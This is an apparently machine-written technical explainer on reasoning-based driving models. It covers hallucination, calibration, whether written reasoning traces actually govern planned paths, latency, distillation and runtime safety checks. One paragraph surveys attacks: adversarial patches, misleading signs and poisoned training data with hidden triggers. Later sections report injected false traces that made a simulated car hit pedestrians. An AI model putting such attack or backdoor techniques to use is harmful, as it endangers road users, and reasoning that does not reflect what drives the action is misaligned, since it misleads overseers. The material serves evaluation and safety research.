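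When an image contains little information, a language model can describe objects that are common in driving scenes but absent from the image. Mammen and colleagues cite two earlier benchmarks in which models kept giving plausible answers from degraded images. Engineers can test for this by supplying blank frames and counting the road users the model mentions. A model can also give too much weight to real objects that don't matter, which might make a policy brake unnecessarily for parked vans. Chembu and colleagues' driving models were on average 7 points less accurate on questions about irrelevant objects than about relevant ones, while the general models had the opposite bias.

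Attackers can also choose the input. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that include printed patches in the camera's view, small changes to images, misleading text, and corrupted training data that makes the model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. A model that can read signs can also read text put up to mislead it. Tests with random fog and glare are a poor guide to this risk, because an attacker searches for the worst case. A sign that fools one car may also fool the rest of its fleet. Li and colleagues list guaranteed robustness for whole trajectories among the unsolved problems.

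### Detecting unfamiliar input

A reasoning trace is a poor indicator of how certain the model is. After "because", the model might assign a probability of 40% to "pedestrian", 35% to "van" and the rest to other words. If it then writes "pedestrian", the sentence reads the same as it would have if the probability had been 99%. Training strengthens this effect, because the labels state causes without expressing doubt and traces that match them receive a higher reward.

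The probabilities behind the words contain more information, but they can also be badly wrong. Expected calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Engineers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. In Mammen and colleagues' test, glare reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy from 42% to 30% and raised its calibration error from 50 to 63 points. If the model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was the sum of the two figures, about 92% without glare and 93% with it. Its answers got much worse, and its confidence didn't fall.

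A warning system also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give 50%. Mammen and colleagues used a score that combines the model's uncertainty about its words with how much the answer depends on the image. The last column below assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, with both curves equally wide.

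| Model and images | AUROC | Wrong answers caught if 10% of right ones trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, clean | 67.0% | about 25% |
| Qwen3.5, glare | 60.0% | about 18% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, clean | 51.7% | about 11% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, dirty lens | 60.5% | about 18% |

For Alpamayo 1.5 with clean images, the score was barely better than chance. These figures are for answers to questions, and a detector built for driving might do better. It could compare the network's internal response to an image with its responses to the training data and raise an alarm when the difference is large. Another method is to sample several trajectories and measure how far apart they are. A wide spread can mean the policy is uncertain, or just that the car could safely either stop or overtake. A narrow spread doesn't show that the policy is right, because all six paths of a copycat policy may keep the same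 speed towards the pedestrian.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose that 0.03% of scenes are unfamiliar, the share that Waymo's search found, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary scenes. In 10,000 scenes, it would catch about three unfamiliar ones and raise about 100 false alarms. For half its alarms to be correct, it could raise a false alarm in only about one of every 3,700 ordinary scenes.

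## Checking whether the stated reasons govern the driving

A reasoning trace is a poor guide to how certain the policy is, but it might still explain why the car brakes, depending on how the trace relates to the driving. Reasoning improves the driving if a model with reasoning plans better paths than one without it. The trace agrees with the path if, for example, it reads "yield" and the car yields. The trace determines the path if a different trace would have led to different driving.

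*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning "functional" if it improves performance and "faithful" if it reflects how the policy chose its action. In the paper's example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the reasoning trace gives the tree as the reason for changing lanes. If the trace is faithful, removing the tree from the images should make the car continue straight.

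A trace can have one of these properties without the others. In Huang and colleagues' tests, training on reasoning labels improved planning in models that generated no text while driving. A faithful trace can also make the driving worse. If the trace describes a red light as green and the path follows the trace, the car runs the light.

### Why agreement can be misleading

A check that only compares the reasoning trace with the path, such as Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward, can't distinguish a network whose stated reasons affect its driving from one whose reasons don't. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the same images can cause both the braking and the sentence about the pedestrian, so the two can match even if the trajectory decoder doesn't use the sentence. Suppose one part of a network determines whether to brake for a pedestrian, another part writes whether there is one,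 and nothing connects the two. If each is right in 95% of scenes and their errors are independent, they agree in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of scenes.

Tests that disturb the camera images have the same problem. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes an experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs. The path moved 5.3 times as far when the trace also changed as when it didn't. This doesn't show that the trace affects the path, because a strong disturbance would tend to change both and a weak one neither.

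### How to test for influence

To find out whether the reasoning trace affects the path, researchers have to change the trace and keep the scene fixed. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) does this with four models.

To test the method, the KAIST team first feeds the model's own trace back in unchanged, using the software that will later insert the edited traces. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check at Uber in *VLADriveBench*, and the path did not change at all in any of the 24 experiments. The KAIST team then edits the trace in five ways, illustrated below with the van scene.

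| Edit | What replaces "Slow down because a pedestrian is entering the lane" |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens of the same length |
| Swap | A decision from another scene, such as "Accelerate to keep up with the vehicle ahead" |
| Rewrite | A different decision composed by a language model, such as "Speed up because the pedestrian has left the lane" |
| Negate | A fixed template, such as "The path ahead is clear, so there is no need to slow down" |

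Any change of wording can disturb the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The team therefore also tests a harmless paraphrase and subtracts its effect:

effect of edit = D(edited path, original path) − D(paraphrase path, original path)

D is the average distance between two paths. If negating the decision moves the path by 0.8 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.2 metres, the effect is 0.6 metres. The paraphrase is needed because the size of a difference in wording doesn't indicate the size of the difference in driving. Tang and colleagues point out that a bin and a stalled car are far apart in language, but a driver avoids both in the same way. Conversely, changing "left" to "right" alters one word and reverses the manoeuvre.

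The team next blanks the cameras and measures how far the path moves. For each model, this distance is the scale for comparing other effects. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 3 metres, a change that moves it by 0.6 metres has 20% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

The last step tests whether the trace depends on the scene. Software erases the object that the trace cites, and the model then writes a new trace and plans a new path. The software must also erase shadows and reflections, because a red glow on the road can reveal an erased car. Five people rated the output of three erasing programs, and the team used the best one, which averaged 4.61 out of 5. The team also discarded scenes in which signs of the object remained.

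Even a perfect erasure can give a misleading result if the scene contains two reasons to brake. Suppose the vehicle ahead is braking as the pedestrian steps out. Removing only the pedestrian may leave the path unchanged, even though the policy would have braked for the pedestrian alone. Testers need to remove each object separately and then both together.

### What the KAIST team found

The team tested the two Alpamayo models on 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's data, and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of nuScenes recordings with language labels. They tested AutoVLA on both sets. The table shows the effect of each edit in metres, after subtracting that of a paraphrase. The last column shows the full shift caused by blanking the cameras, without that subtraction.

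| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |

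Changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace moved its path 14 to 19% as much as changing the camera input did. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly only when the decisions in its trace were rewritten. AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing or meaningless text (16% of the camera effect on average) than to altered meaning (3%). Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

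Removing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace moved its path hardly any further than paraphrasing the trace did. The model apparently plans much the same path from the images alone, and the text matters mainly when it contradicts the images. This fits Wagner and colleagues' finding that blocking the decoder's access to the text slightly improved the model's scores. It also means a wrong trace could harm the driving more than a correct one helps it.

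The 14 to 19% doesn't measure how much of the decision comes from the text. At 40 km/h, changing "keep your speed" to "stop" should move the path by tens of metres, while changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move it by about one metre. A fairer scale would compare each shift with the shift the new text should produce. The average could also combine scenes where the path followed the new text fully with scenes where it didn't react. And because the measure ignores direction, the path could have moved the wrong way and still counted as a response.

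The comparison between models is also uneven. The swap, rewrite and negate edits changed Alpamayo's whole trace but only one part of AutoVLA's longer reasoning. In ORION, they changed the justification that follows the recommended action. If the recommendation itself stayed in place, ORION may have followed that unedited text. Deleting all the text also gives AutoVLA an input unlike anything in its training, so a large change in its output may reflect the unfamiliar input more than dependence on the text.

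The greater sensitivity of Alpamayo 1.5 may come from its language backbone or its training data rather than from reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues state that it differs from Alpamayo-R1 only in post-training, which was supervised for Alpamayo-R1 and also included reinforcement learning for Alpamayo 1.5. But NVIDIA lists different backbones for the two models, and Nguyen and colleagues say the newer one had more training data. Nguyen and colleagues also found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 and credit reinforcement learning for the difference, but their comparison doesn't separate it from these other changes either. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require testing the same model just before and just after it.

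When the team erased the cited object, the new traces stopped mentioning it, which suggests that the models weren't just naming objects common in traffic. But the new path didn't always match the new trace. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left, but the path stayed about the same. The paper gives examples of such mismatches but doesn't report how often they occur.

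### Whether the car goes the way it stated

The KAIST team also compared the unedited traces with the unedited paths. It selected traces that stated a move to the left or right, then recorded which side of the starting direction the path ended on.

| Model and data | Ended on the stated side | Typical gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
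| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo results are no better than chance, but the endpoint is a poor test of a brief nudge. A car that moves half a metre left to pass the van and then returns to the middle of its lane ends up almost exactly where it would have been without the nudge, so a tiny difference in either direction decides whether the trace counts as correct.

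Bends in the road cause larger errors. At 40 km/h a car covers 71 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle bend with a radius of 200 metres, that moves it about 12.6 metres to one side (71² ÷ (2 × 200)). If the road bends right and the car nudges half a metre left, it still ends up about 12 metres to the right, and the test counts the trace as wrong. Yu and colleagues found that automated judges detected mismatches better when they received the path's position relative to its lane as well as the raw coordinates.

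AutoVLA's large gap between endpoints suggests that many of its statements were about turns at junctions, for which the endpoint works well. The test may therefore have been easier for AutoVLA than for Alpamayo.

Yu and colleagues labelled by hand 150 pairs of traces and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in AlpaSim. They judged 100 of the traces reliable, meaning accurate about the scene, safe and logical. The path failed to carry out the stated manoeuvre in 26 of those 100. This 26% rate isn't directly comparable with the KAIST figure, because it covers all kinds of decision and leaves out the unreliable traces, but it still suggests that the 54% contradiction rate comes largely from the endpoint test. A better test would measure the largest sideways movement from the lane centre during the manoeuvre.

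AutoVLA nearly always went the way it stated, but the stated decision had little influence on its path. Negating the decision moved the path by only about 1% of the camera response. Rewriting it moved the path by 8 to 10%, so the text does have some influence. Most of the agreement probably arises because the text and the path both respond to the same junction and driving instruction.

### Why other studies reach different conclusions

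Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION and the Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. ORION's reasoning traces matched its driving in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5 did much worse in some scenes, and its traces matched its driving in only 13% of cases when a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead. This is partly because the Alpamayo models slowed early and were already crawling while the trace still called for slowing down.

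Replacing the traces gave the opposite result. ORION's text can affect its path, but not through its meaning. The researchers took a trace after which ORION had braked and inserted it at every step of another drive, which shortened the planned path in 82% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order had almost the same effect (81% and 0.43 metres), and repeating the word "depicts" nearly doubled the average reduction to 0.85 metres. Of the traces the researchers wrote by hand, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more.

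Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its reasoning trace. On an empty street, a trace about a car ahead shortened the path planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 metres, a trace about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08. When the model then drove with the false trace about a car in place, after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than it otherwise would have. A steady deceleration that shortens the path by 0.39 metres in two seconds would shorten it by only 3.4 metres in 5.9, so the effect probably built up as each new plan started from a lower speed.

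The text could also override the cameras. The researchers placed a real obstacle on the simulated road and inserted a trace stating that the road was clear. Without the false trace, the model always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane, the model stopped every time despite the false trace. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text overrides the cameras when the obstacle is hard to see. Four trials per condition are too few to establish how hard to see an obstacle must be for this to happen, but seven collisions in eight pedestrian trials show that false text can be dangerous.

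The images in these tests differed from the real video Alpamayo was trained on, so its camera input may have had less influence than usual. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of the effects as an upper limit.

Chembu and colleagues found that the reasoning text had no measurable influence on the path Alpamayo 1.5 planned. They took one scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light, and inserted five reasoning traces with conflicting advice, including emergency braking and turns in both directions. The model planned nearly the same path each time, even after they blocked its access to the images and the car's recent motion, when the text should have been the main information left. OpenREAD's paths, by contrast, spread apart once the images were removed.

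A result from one scene can't outweigh results from hundreds, and this one may have a technical explanation. Elsewhere, the study used prompts that had Alpamayo 1.5 write its path as coordinates in text, but the model normally plans with a separate decoder. If this experiment used the same prompts, it tested the text coordinates rather than the decoder output that would steer a car.

| Study | What changed | Scenes | Result for Alpamayo 1.5 |
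|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | The meaning of the trace | 349 real events | Path moves 0.48 to 0.64 m more than after a paraphrase |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A false trace at every step | Simulated streets | Car loses up to 20 m in 5.9 s |
| Chembu and colleagues | Five conflicting traces | One real scene | No visible change |
| Wagner and colleagues | Decoder's access to the trace blocked | Rare real scenes | Score rises slightly |

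Most of these results are compatible. Removing a trace tests whether the model needs it, while replacing it with a false one tests whether it can mislead the model. It seems that Alpamayo 1.5 can plan without a trace but can also be misled by a false one. A false trace also has more influence when the images are unfamiliar and when it stays long enough for its effects to build up. Chembu and colleagues judged their result from plotted curves, on which a shift of half a metre would be easy to miss. The KAIST figures are the best guide to the size of the effect in normal use, because they come from the kind of video the model trained on. The Uber tests give better evidence about the direction of the effect.

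As Manalu and colleagues describe it, Song and colleagues trained their own driving models with and without written reasoning, images and background information given as text. Planning stayed strong without the reasoning or the images but got worse without the background text. They therefore proposed the "reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis", that written reasoning is a by-product of planning and doesn't influence it. If the background text included the car's recent motion, the models may just have learned to continue that motion, which is the copycat problem.

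Their experiment shows that a model can learn to plan without reasoning when training gives it no other way, but a model trained with reasoning may still use it to plan. The hypothesis fits ORION and much of AutoVLA's behaviour, but not Alpamayo 1.5, whose path changes when the meaning of its reasoning trace changes. Deleting the trace made little difference, however, which gives the hypothesis some support.

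### Training for faithfulness

In July 2026, Foutter and colleagues tried to use reinforcement learning to make reasoning traces more faithful. They first checked whether ordinary reinforcement learning already does this. An annotator compared traces from Alpamayo checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, judging whether the traces differed and whether each fitted the scene. The path often improved even when the trace stayed the same or got worse, so better driving doesn't imply better reasons. The two aren't entirely separate, though, since sideways errors fell most reliably when the trace improved.

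They then trained a critic called Pinocchio. It requires a trace in a fixed order: a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, followed by the path. The critic estimates the probability c that each of five pairs is consistent:

- the images and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

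The reward adds the logarithms of these probabilities to a penalty for path error:

reward = −(path error) + Σ λ·log c

The weights λ set the importance of each pair. If all five probabilities are 0.9, their logarithms add up to −0.53. If one falls to 0.1, the total falls to −2.72, so a single inconsistent pair lowers the total sharply even when the other four are consistent. This scoring is stricter than Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward.

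On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five pairs were consistent in 61.4% of outputs. A version whose reward came from a language model comparing its reasoning with an expert's reached 57.5%, and one rewarded only for reducing path error reached 43.4%. The paper reports these differences as gains of 4% and 18%, meaning percentage points. The most consistent version had an average path error of 4.32 metres, compared with 4.17 metres for the version trained on path error alone.

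Google's language model Gemini judged the outputs in this test and had also labelled the examples Pinocchio learned from, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. This is less worrying because Gemini's labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases. The version trained with the language-model judge matched its descriptions to the scene more often than Pinocchio did (77% against 69%), so Pinocchio's lead comes mainly from the links between the trace and the path.

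The researchers also used an image editor to add hazards, such as a falling cyclist or a fire on the road, to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio model responded correctly in both its reasoning trace and its path in only 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes versus three.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A policy can write a perfectly consistent trace but compute its path without using the text, and it would still get a perfect Pinocchio score. One of their baselines used counterfactual changes to the reasoning as a training signal, but the evaluation measured only consistency and path error, so it can't show whether that training made the path depend more on the trace. The KAIST edits would be a useful test for both models.

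If the path follows the trace closely, it also follows the trace's mistakes. A third of the traces that Yu and colleagues labelled were unreliable, and 43 of those 50 contained a claim that the images didn't support. Only 16 of 42 traces about lane changes were reliable, compared with 40 of 52 about following another vehicle. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because errors in the text don't affect a policy whose driving doesn't depend on it, but the text can't explain that driving either. Developers therefore need accurate traces before they train for faithfulness.

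### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also look for reasons in the network's internal values. One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something like "pedestrian near the lane" from the values at one layer. If the probe succeeds on new scenes, that layer contains information about pedestrians. The path may not depend on that information, just as the car may not have braked for a pedestrian it correctly described. To test whether the path depends on it, engineers have to change the internal values, for example by replacing them with those from the same scene without the pedestrian, and see whether the path changes.

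Attention maps show how much weight the network gives each image patch when it computes an output. A network can attend to a patch and still make little use of it, so a bright spot over a pedestrian does not establish that the pedestrian affected the plan. Engineers can use the map to choose which patches to test, then block each one and rerun the planner to see whether the plan changes.

Chembu and colleagues examined the layers themselves. They measured how many independent directions a layer's values vary in, called its effective rank:

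effective rank = exp(−Σ p·ln p)

Here p is the share of the variation that lies along each direction. If the variation is split equally among four directions, the effective rank is 4, and if nearly all of it lies along one, the rank is close to 1. On three of the four types of question, the effective rank of Alpamayo 1.5's last ten layers averaged between 1.4 and 3.7, compared with 43 to 58 in Cosmos-Reason-2. Those layers also hardly changed the model's prediction of the next word. OpenREAD's last layers showed no such collapse, so driving training doesn't always cause it. The measurement shows that one training recipe left part of the network contributing almost nothing when the model answers questions, but it doesn't show which objects control the path.

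Some models replace written reasons with predicted images or maps of occupied space. These can show the pedestrian's predicted position more precisely than a sentence can. Tang and colleagues warn that a realistic prediction isn't necessarily useful for planning. Engineers can test these predictions the same way they test text, by moving the predicted pedestrian out of the lane and checking whether the path changes.

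### What a crash investigator could conclude

Suppose the car hits the pedestrian beside the van, and the log contains the trace "slow down, because a pedestrian is entering the lane". The investigator can conclude that the model produced these words before the crash, but not that the decoder used them or that the car slowed because of the pedestrian. If the video shows the pedestrian when the model produced the words, the network had probably detected the pedestrian, though it might have written a familiar phrase by chance.

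A trace that leaves out the pedestrian is just as hard to interpret. The network may have missed the pedestrian, or detected them but written about the van instead. A developer who concludes from the omission that perception failed could add recordings of pedestrians when the fault was in the planning.

The investigator needs a replay. It requires the exact camera images, the car's recent motion, the navigation instruction, the software version and the random noise from which the decoder started. With all of these, the replay should reproduce the original path, and the investigator can then change one thing at a time. Because other noise could have led to another path, it's also worth repeating each version many times. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

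| Replay | Runs in which the car brakes |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 96 of 100 |
| Pedestrian erased | 94 of 100 |
| Vehicle ahead erased | 9 of 100 |
| Trace changed to "the road is clear" | 95 of 100 |

In this case the car was braking for the vehicle ahead. The pedestrian and the trace made little difference, though someone reading only the log would have thought that both mattered.

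## Running the policy in a car: response time, distillation and safety checks

The policy in the car has to finish planning before the scene changes. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that one plan takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. If the reasoning text took a full second to generate, the car would travel about 14 metres.

### How far the car travels before it reacts

NVIDIA reported the 99-millisecond figure alongside its road tests but measured it on a workstation graphics card. Other teams have measured much longer times for the publicly downloadable models.

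| Model and machine | Time per plan | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, workstation card, NVIDIA's timing | 99 ms | 1.4 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, workstation card | 717 ms | 10 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, same card, after optimisation | 151 ms | 2.1 m |
| Alpamayo 1, small desktop AI computer | about 4 s | 56 m |

The 717 and 151 millisecond times come from *FlashDrive*, which used the same type of card as NVIDIA. NVIDIA's version generated a token every 1.75 milliseconds, while the downloadable model took about 18. NVIDIA may have timed a smaller model, used much faster software, or both. A developer who downloads Alpamayo therefore can't assume that it will plan in 99 milliseconds. If planning takes 717 milliseconds, a car approaching the parked van at 40 km/h would hit the pedestrian even on a dry road, because it must start braking within 0.66 seconds.

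The delay can approach twice the planning time, because a pedestrian may appear just after the cameras capture an image. The system then finishes a plan that leaves the pedestrian out before it starts another. For the optimised model, the delay can approach 0.3 seconds, which is too slow for the wet road, where the car has 0.24 seconds.

The length of the text also varies. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, the source of the four-second figure, found that the model usually generates 11 to 20 tokens, but its default limit is 256. At the measured ten tokens a second, 20 tokens take two seconds and 256 would take more than 25. A safety argument requires a limit on the delay, so engineers have to set a lower maximum and decide what the decoder should do if the text is cut off mid-sentence.

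*SWIFT* (2026), which describes a driving model with separate fast and slow parts, measured the effect of delay on 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score was 75.6 out of 100 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500, and 11.3 with 1,000. At the longest delay, the policy succeeded on fewer than 1% of routes. The policy made fewer decisions as the delay grew, because it started each plan only when the previous one took effect. The lower scores therefore reflect both older information and less frequent decisions.

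### Speeding up the reasoning or planning without waiting for it

Besides shortening the trace or keeping it in hidden states, developers can remove repeated work. Three-quarters of the images in each Alpamayo 1.5 input were also in the previous input, so *FlashDrive* processes only the new images and reuses stored results for the rest. A small draft model proposes eight tokens at a time. The main model checks them in one pass and accepts 5.6 on average, which cuts text generation from 272 to 58 milliseconds.

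The stored results differ slightly from what the model would compute from scratch. Reusing them raised the average error of a single path by about 0.3 metres, until the researchers retrained the trajectory decoder. The language part was much less affected, so a developer who checked only the reasoning traces could have missed the increase in path error.

Alpamayo 1 also writes a separate trace for every path it proposes. In the latency study, using one trace for all six paths and streamlining the decoder cut the time from 13.3 to 4.1 seconds. In separate tests of the shared trace, the best-of-six path error rose only from 0.725 to 0.743 metres, and the average distance before a simulated failure was 137 metres instead of 132. This fits the evidence that the wording of the trace has limited influence on the path.

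Another option is to reason only when a scene requires it, as NVIDIA designed Alpamayo 2 Edge to do. With Alpamayo-R1's timings, a policy that reasons in 5% of its plans would average 32.5 milliseconds per plan. It would still need 99 milliseconds in difficult scenes, where a delay is most likely to matter. The system also has to detect that a scene is difficult, and if the network misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian can't trigger the reasoning.

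A fast planner can avoid waiting for the slow model by using its latest stored results. In *AutoMoT* (2026), this reduced the time per plan from 117 to 37 milliseconds with almost no loss of planning quality. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design in closed loop. Its language model updates an internal description of the scene five times a second, while a small planner combines that description with the current image 20 times a second. The researchers trained the planner on descriptions of random age so that it would learn to compensate for old ones.

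| Result in CARLA | Original model | With the fast planner |
|---|---|---|
| Route completed | 37% | 94% |
| Driving score | 28.8 | 32.9 |
| Collisions with fixed objects per km | 10.3 | 2.2 |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 3.2 | 11.2 |

The overall score improved, although the car hit other vehicles more than three times as often per kilometre. Some of the increase in collisions may come from reaching traffic that the original model never reached, but Li and colleagues conclude that the planner hasn't learned to handle that traffic safely. The simulator also paused until the planner finished each step. A full step took 58 milliseconds, longer than the 50 available, so on a real road the system would have missed its target of 20 decisions a second.

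*DrivingBench* (2026) gives an extreme example of late decisions. It tested general-purpose language models as drivers of a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while the models reasoned. The median gap before a new motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. By the time the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically driven about 4 metres since the model's last image. The distance was that short only because the car was crawling. At 50 km/h, it would cover 68 metres in 4.9 seconds.

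The harm from late advice depends on what it recommends. If "slow down for the parked van" arrives a second late, the car may slow unnecessarily after passing the van. When "the lane is clear" arrives that late, a pedestrian may already have stepped into the lane. The fast planner therefore needs the capture time of the camera images behind each piece of advice, and it should discard advice to proceed after a shorter delay than advice to slow down.

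### What the student inherits from its teacher

Large models also need more memory than a car can provide. According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 2 Super uses about 76 gigabytes with seven cameras, while DRIVE AGX Thor, the company's computer for cars, has 64. Developers therefore use the large Alpamayo models to train a smaller one that fits in the car, a process called distillation.

The developer runs the teacher on many scenes and trains the student to reproduce its outputs. A simple training objective is to minimise

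loss = ‖x_student − x_teacher‖² + λ·KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

Here x is the planned path, p is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, KL measures the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities, and λ sets the weight given to the words. The probabilities contain more information than the finished sentence. For example, they can show that the teacher gave "pedestrian" and "van" almost equal probability. Developers can also train the student to match some of the teacher's internal values.

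A student model can copy its teacher's sentences without acquiring the ability behind them. *Drive-KD* (2026), which distils language models for driving, finds that reasoning is the hardest ability to transfer to smaller models. It recommends testing any student in closed loop and in rare scenes. *RT-VLA* (2026) keeps the student's ability to comment on the scene but separates the slow language analysis from real-time planning. This saves time, but it gives engineers even less reason to treat the commentary as an explanation of the car's planned path.

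Developers can filter out some of the teacher's mistakes before the student learns them. In *Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations* (2026), the teacher chooses a driving strategy, and a conventional controller carries it out in CARLA. The student learns only from choices that didn't lead to a collision. This removes every scene where the teacher failed, so the student may get no examples of the hardest situations. Developers can use the rejected scenes to test the student.

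| Evidence about the teacher | What it is worth for the student |
|---|---|
| Hazard list and driving requirements | Carries over, with additions for the student's own design |
| Known gaps and errors in the training labels | Carries over as a list of likely weaknesses |
| Scenes in which the teacher failed | Carries over as test cases |
| Collision and off-road rates | Must be measured again |
| Effects of fog, glare and unfamiliar places | Must be measured again |
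| Influence of the trace on the path | Must be measured again |
| Response time | Must be measured again on the car's computer |

Testing the teacher can reveal problems to look for in the student, but good results are only weak evidence that the student is safe. Suppose the teacher plans a dangerous path in one of every 100,000 scenes, and the student's path differs noticeably from the teacher's in one of every 1,000. If 1% of those differences are dangerous, they add one more dangerous path per 100,000 scenes. The student would then plan dangerous paths about twice as often as the teacher, even though their paths closely match in 99.9% of scenes.

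Developers also save memory and time by storing the student's numbers less precisely, which is called quantisation. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. *FlashDrive* uses 4-bit numbers for the language model's parameters but keeps the decoder at 16 bits, because small numerical errors in the decoder affect the path more directly.

*ASENA* (2026) reduced a navigation policy's precision from 16 to 8 bits to run it on a humanoid robot's computer, which belongs to the same Thor family as NVIDIA's car computer. The 8-bit version produced exactly the same trajectory as the original on 75% of 256 test inputs. Keeping the image-processing part at 16 bits raised this to 83%. Many of the remaining differences may be harmless, since a change at a single point counts as a mismatch. But a developer who tested only the 16-bit version would not have tested the policy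 the robot runs.

Moving the same model to another chip can have a similar effect. Chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. If two words are almost equally likely, this tiny change can make the model choose the other one and continue from there. Response time also increases if the computer slows down when it gets hot. The final tests therefore need to use the same software, number precision and computer as the car, at the temperatures the computer will experience.

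### Checking the path before the car follows it

Separate software can test a path from either the teacher or the student model before the path reaches the steering and brakes. This software can catch a mistake only if it receives correct information about the scene.

| Check | What the system has to detect | How it can fail together with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Collision check | The position, size and likely movement of every road user | The van hides the pedestrian from the cameras that both use |
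| Road-boundary check | Kerbs and lane edges, from sensors or a map | Roadworks have moved the lane, and both use the old map |
| Responsibility-sensitive safety | The distance and speed of other vehicles, and where its view is blocked | Glare hides the vehicle ahead, so there is no distance to check |
| Rule-based planner in parallel | Objects, lanes and signals | Both planners use the same faulty image-processing network |
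| Minimal-risk stop | A failure, and a safe place to stop | No part of the system detects the failure, so the car drives on |

A collision check moves an outline of the car along the planned path and compares it with the predicted positions of other road users. The software can reject a path that overlaps with a pedestrian's predicted position two seconds ahead, but the same path passes if the pedestrian is wrongly predicted to wait at the kerb. A boundary check tests whether the outline stays on the road, but it may wrongly reject a path that crosses the centre line to get round a broken-down lorry.

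Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns rules of careful driving into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a during that time and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

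Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The distance is 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1, or 22.8 metres. With a response time of one second, it rises to 34.4 metres. An extra half-second of reasoning therefore adds 11.6 metres to the gap the car must keep.

The formula rules out a rear-end collision only if its assumptions are true. On ice, the car may not be able to brake at 4 m/s², and a sensor that overestimates the gap by 5 metres makes an unsafe distance look acceptable. RSS also requires caution where the view is blocked, so it could make the car slow down beside the van before anyone appears, but only if the software recognises that the van might be hiding someone.

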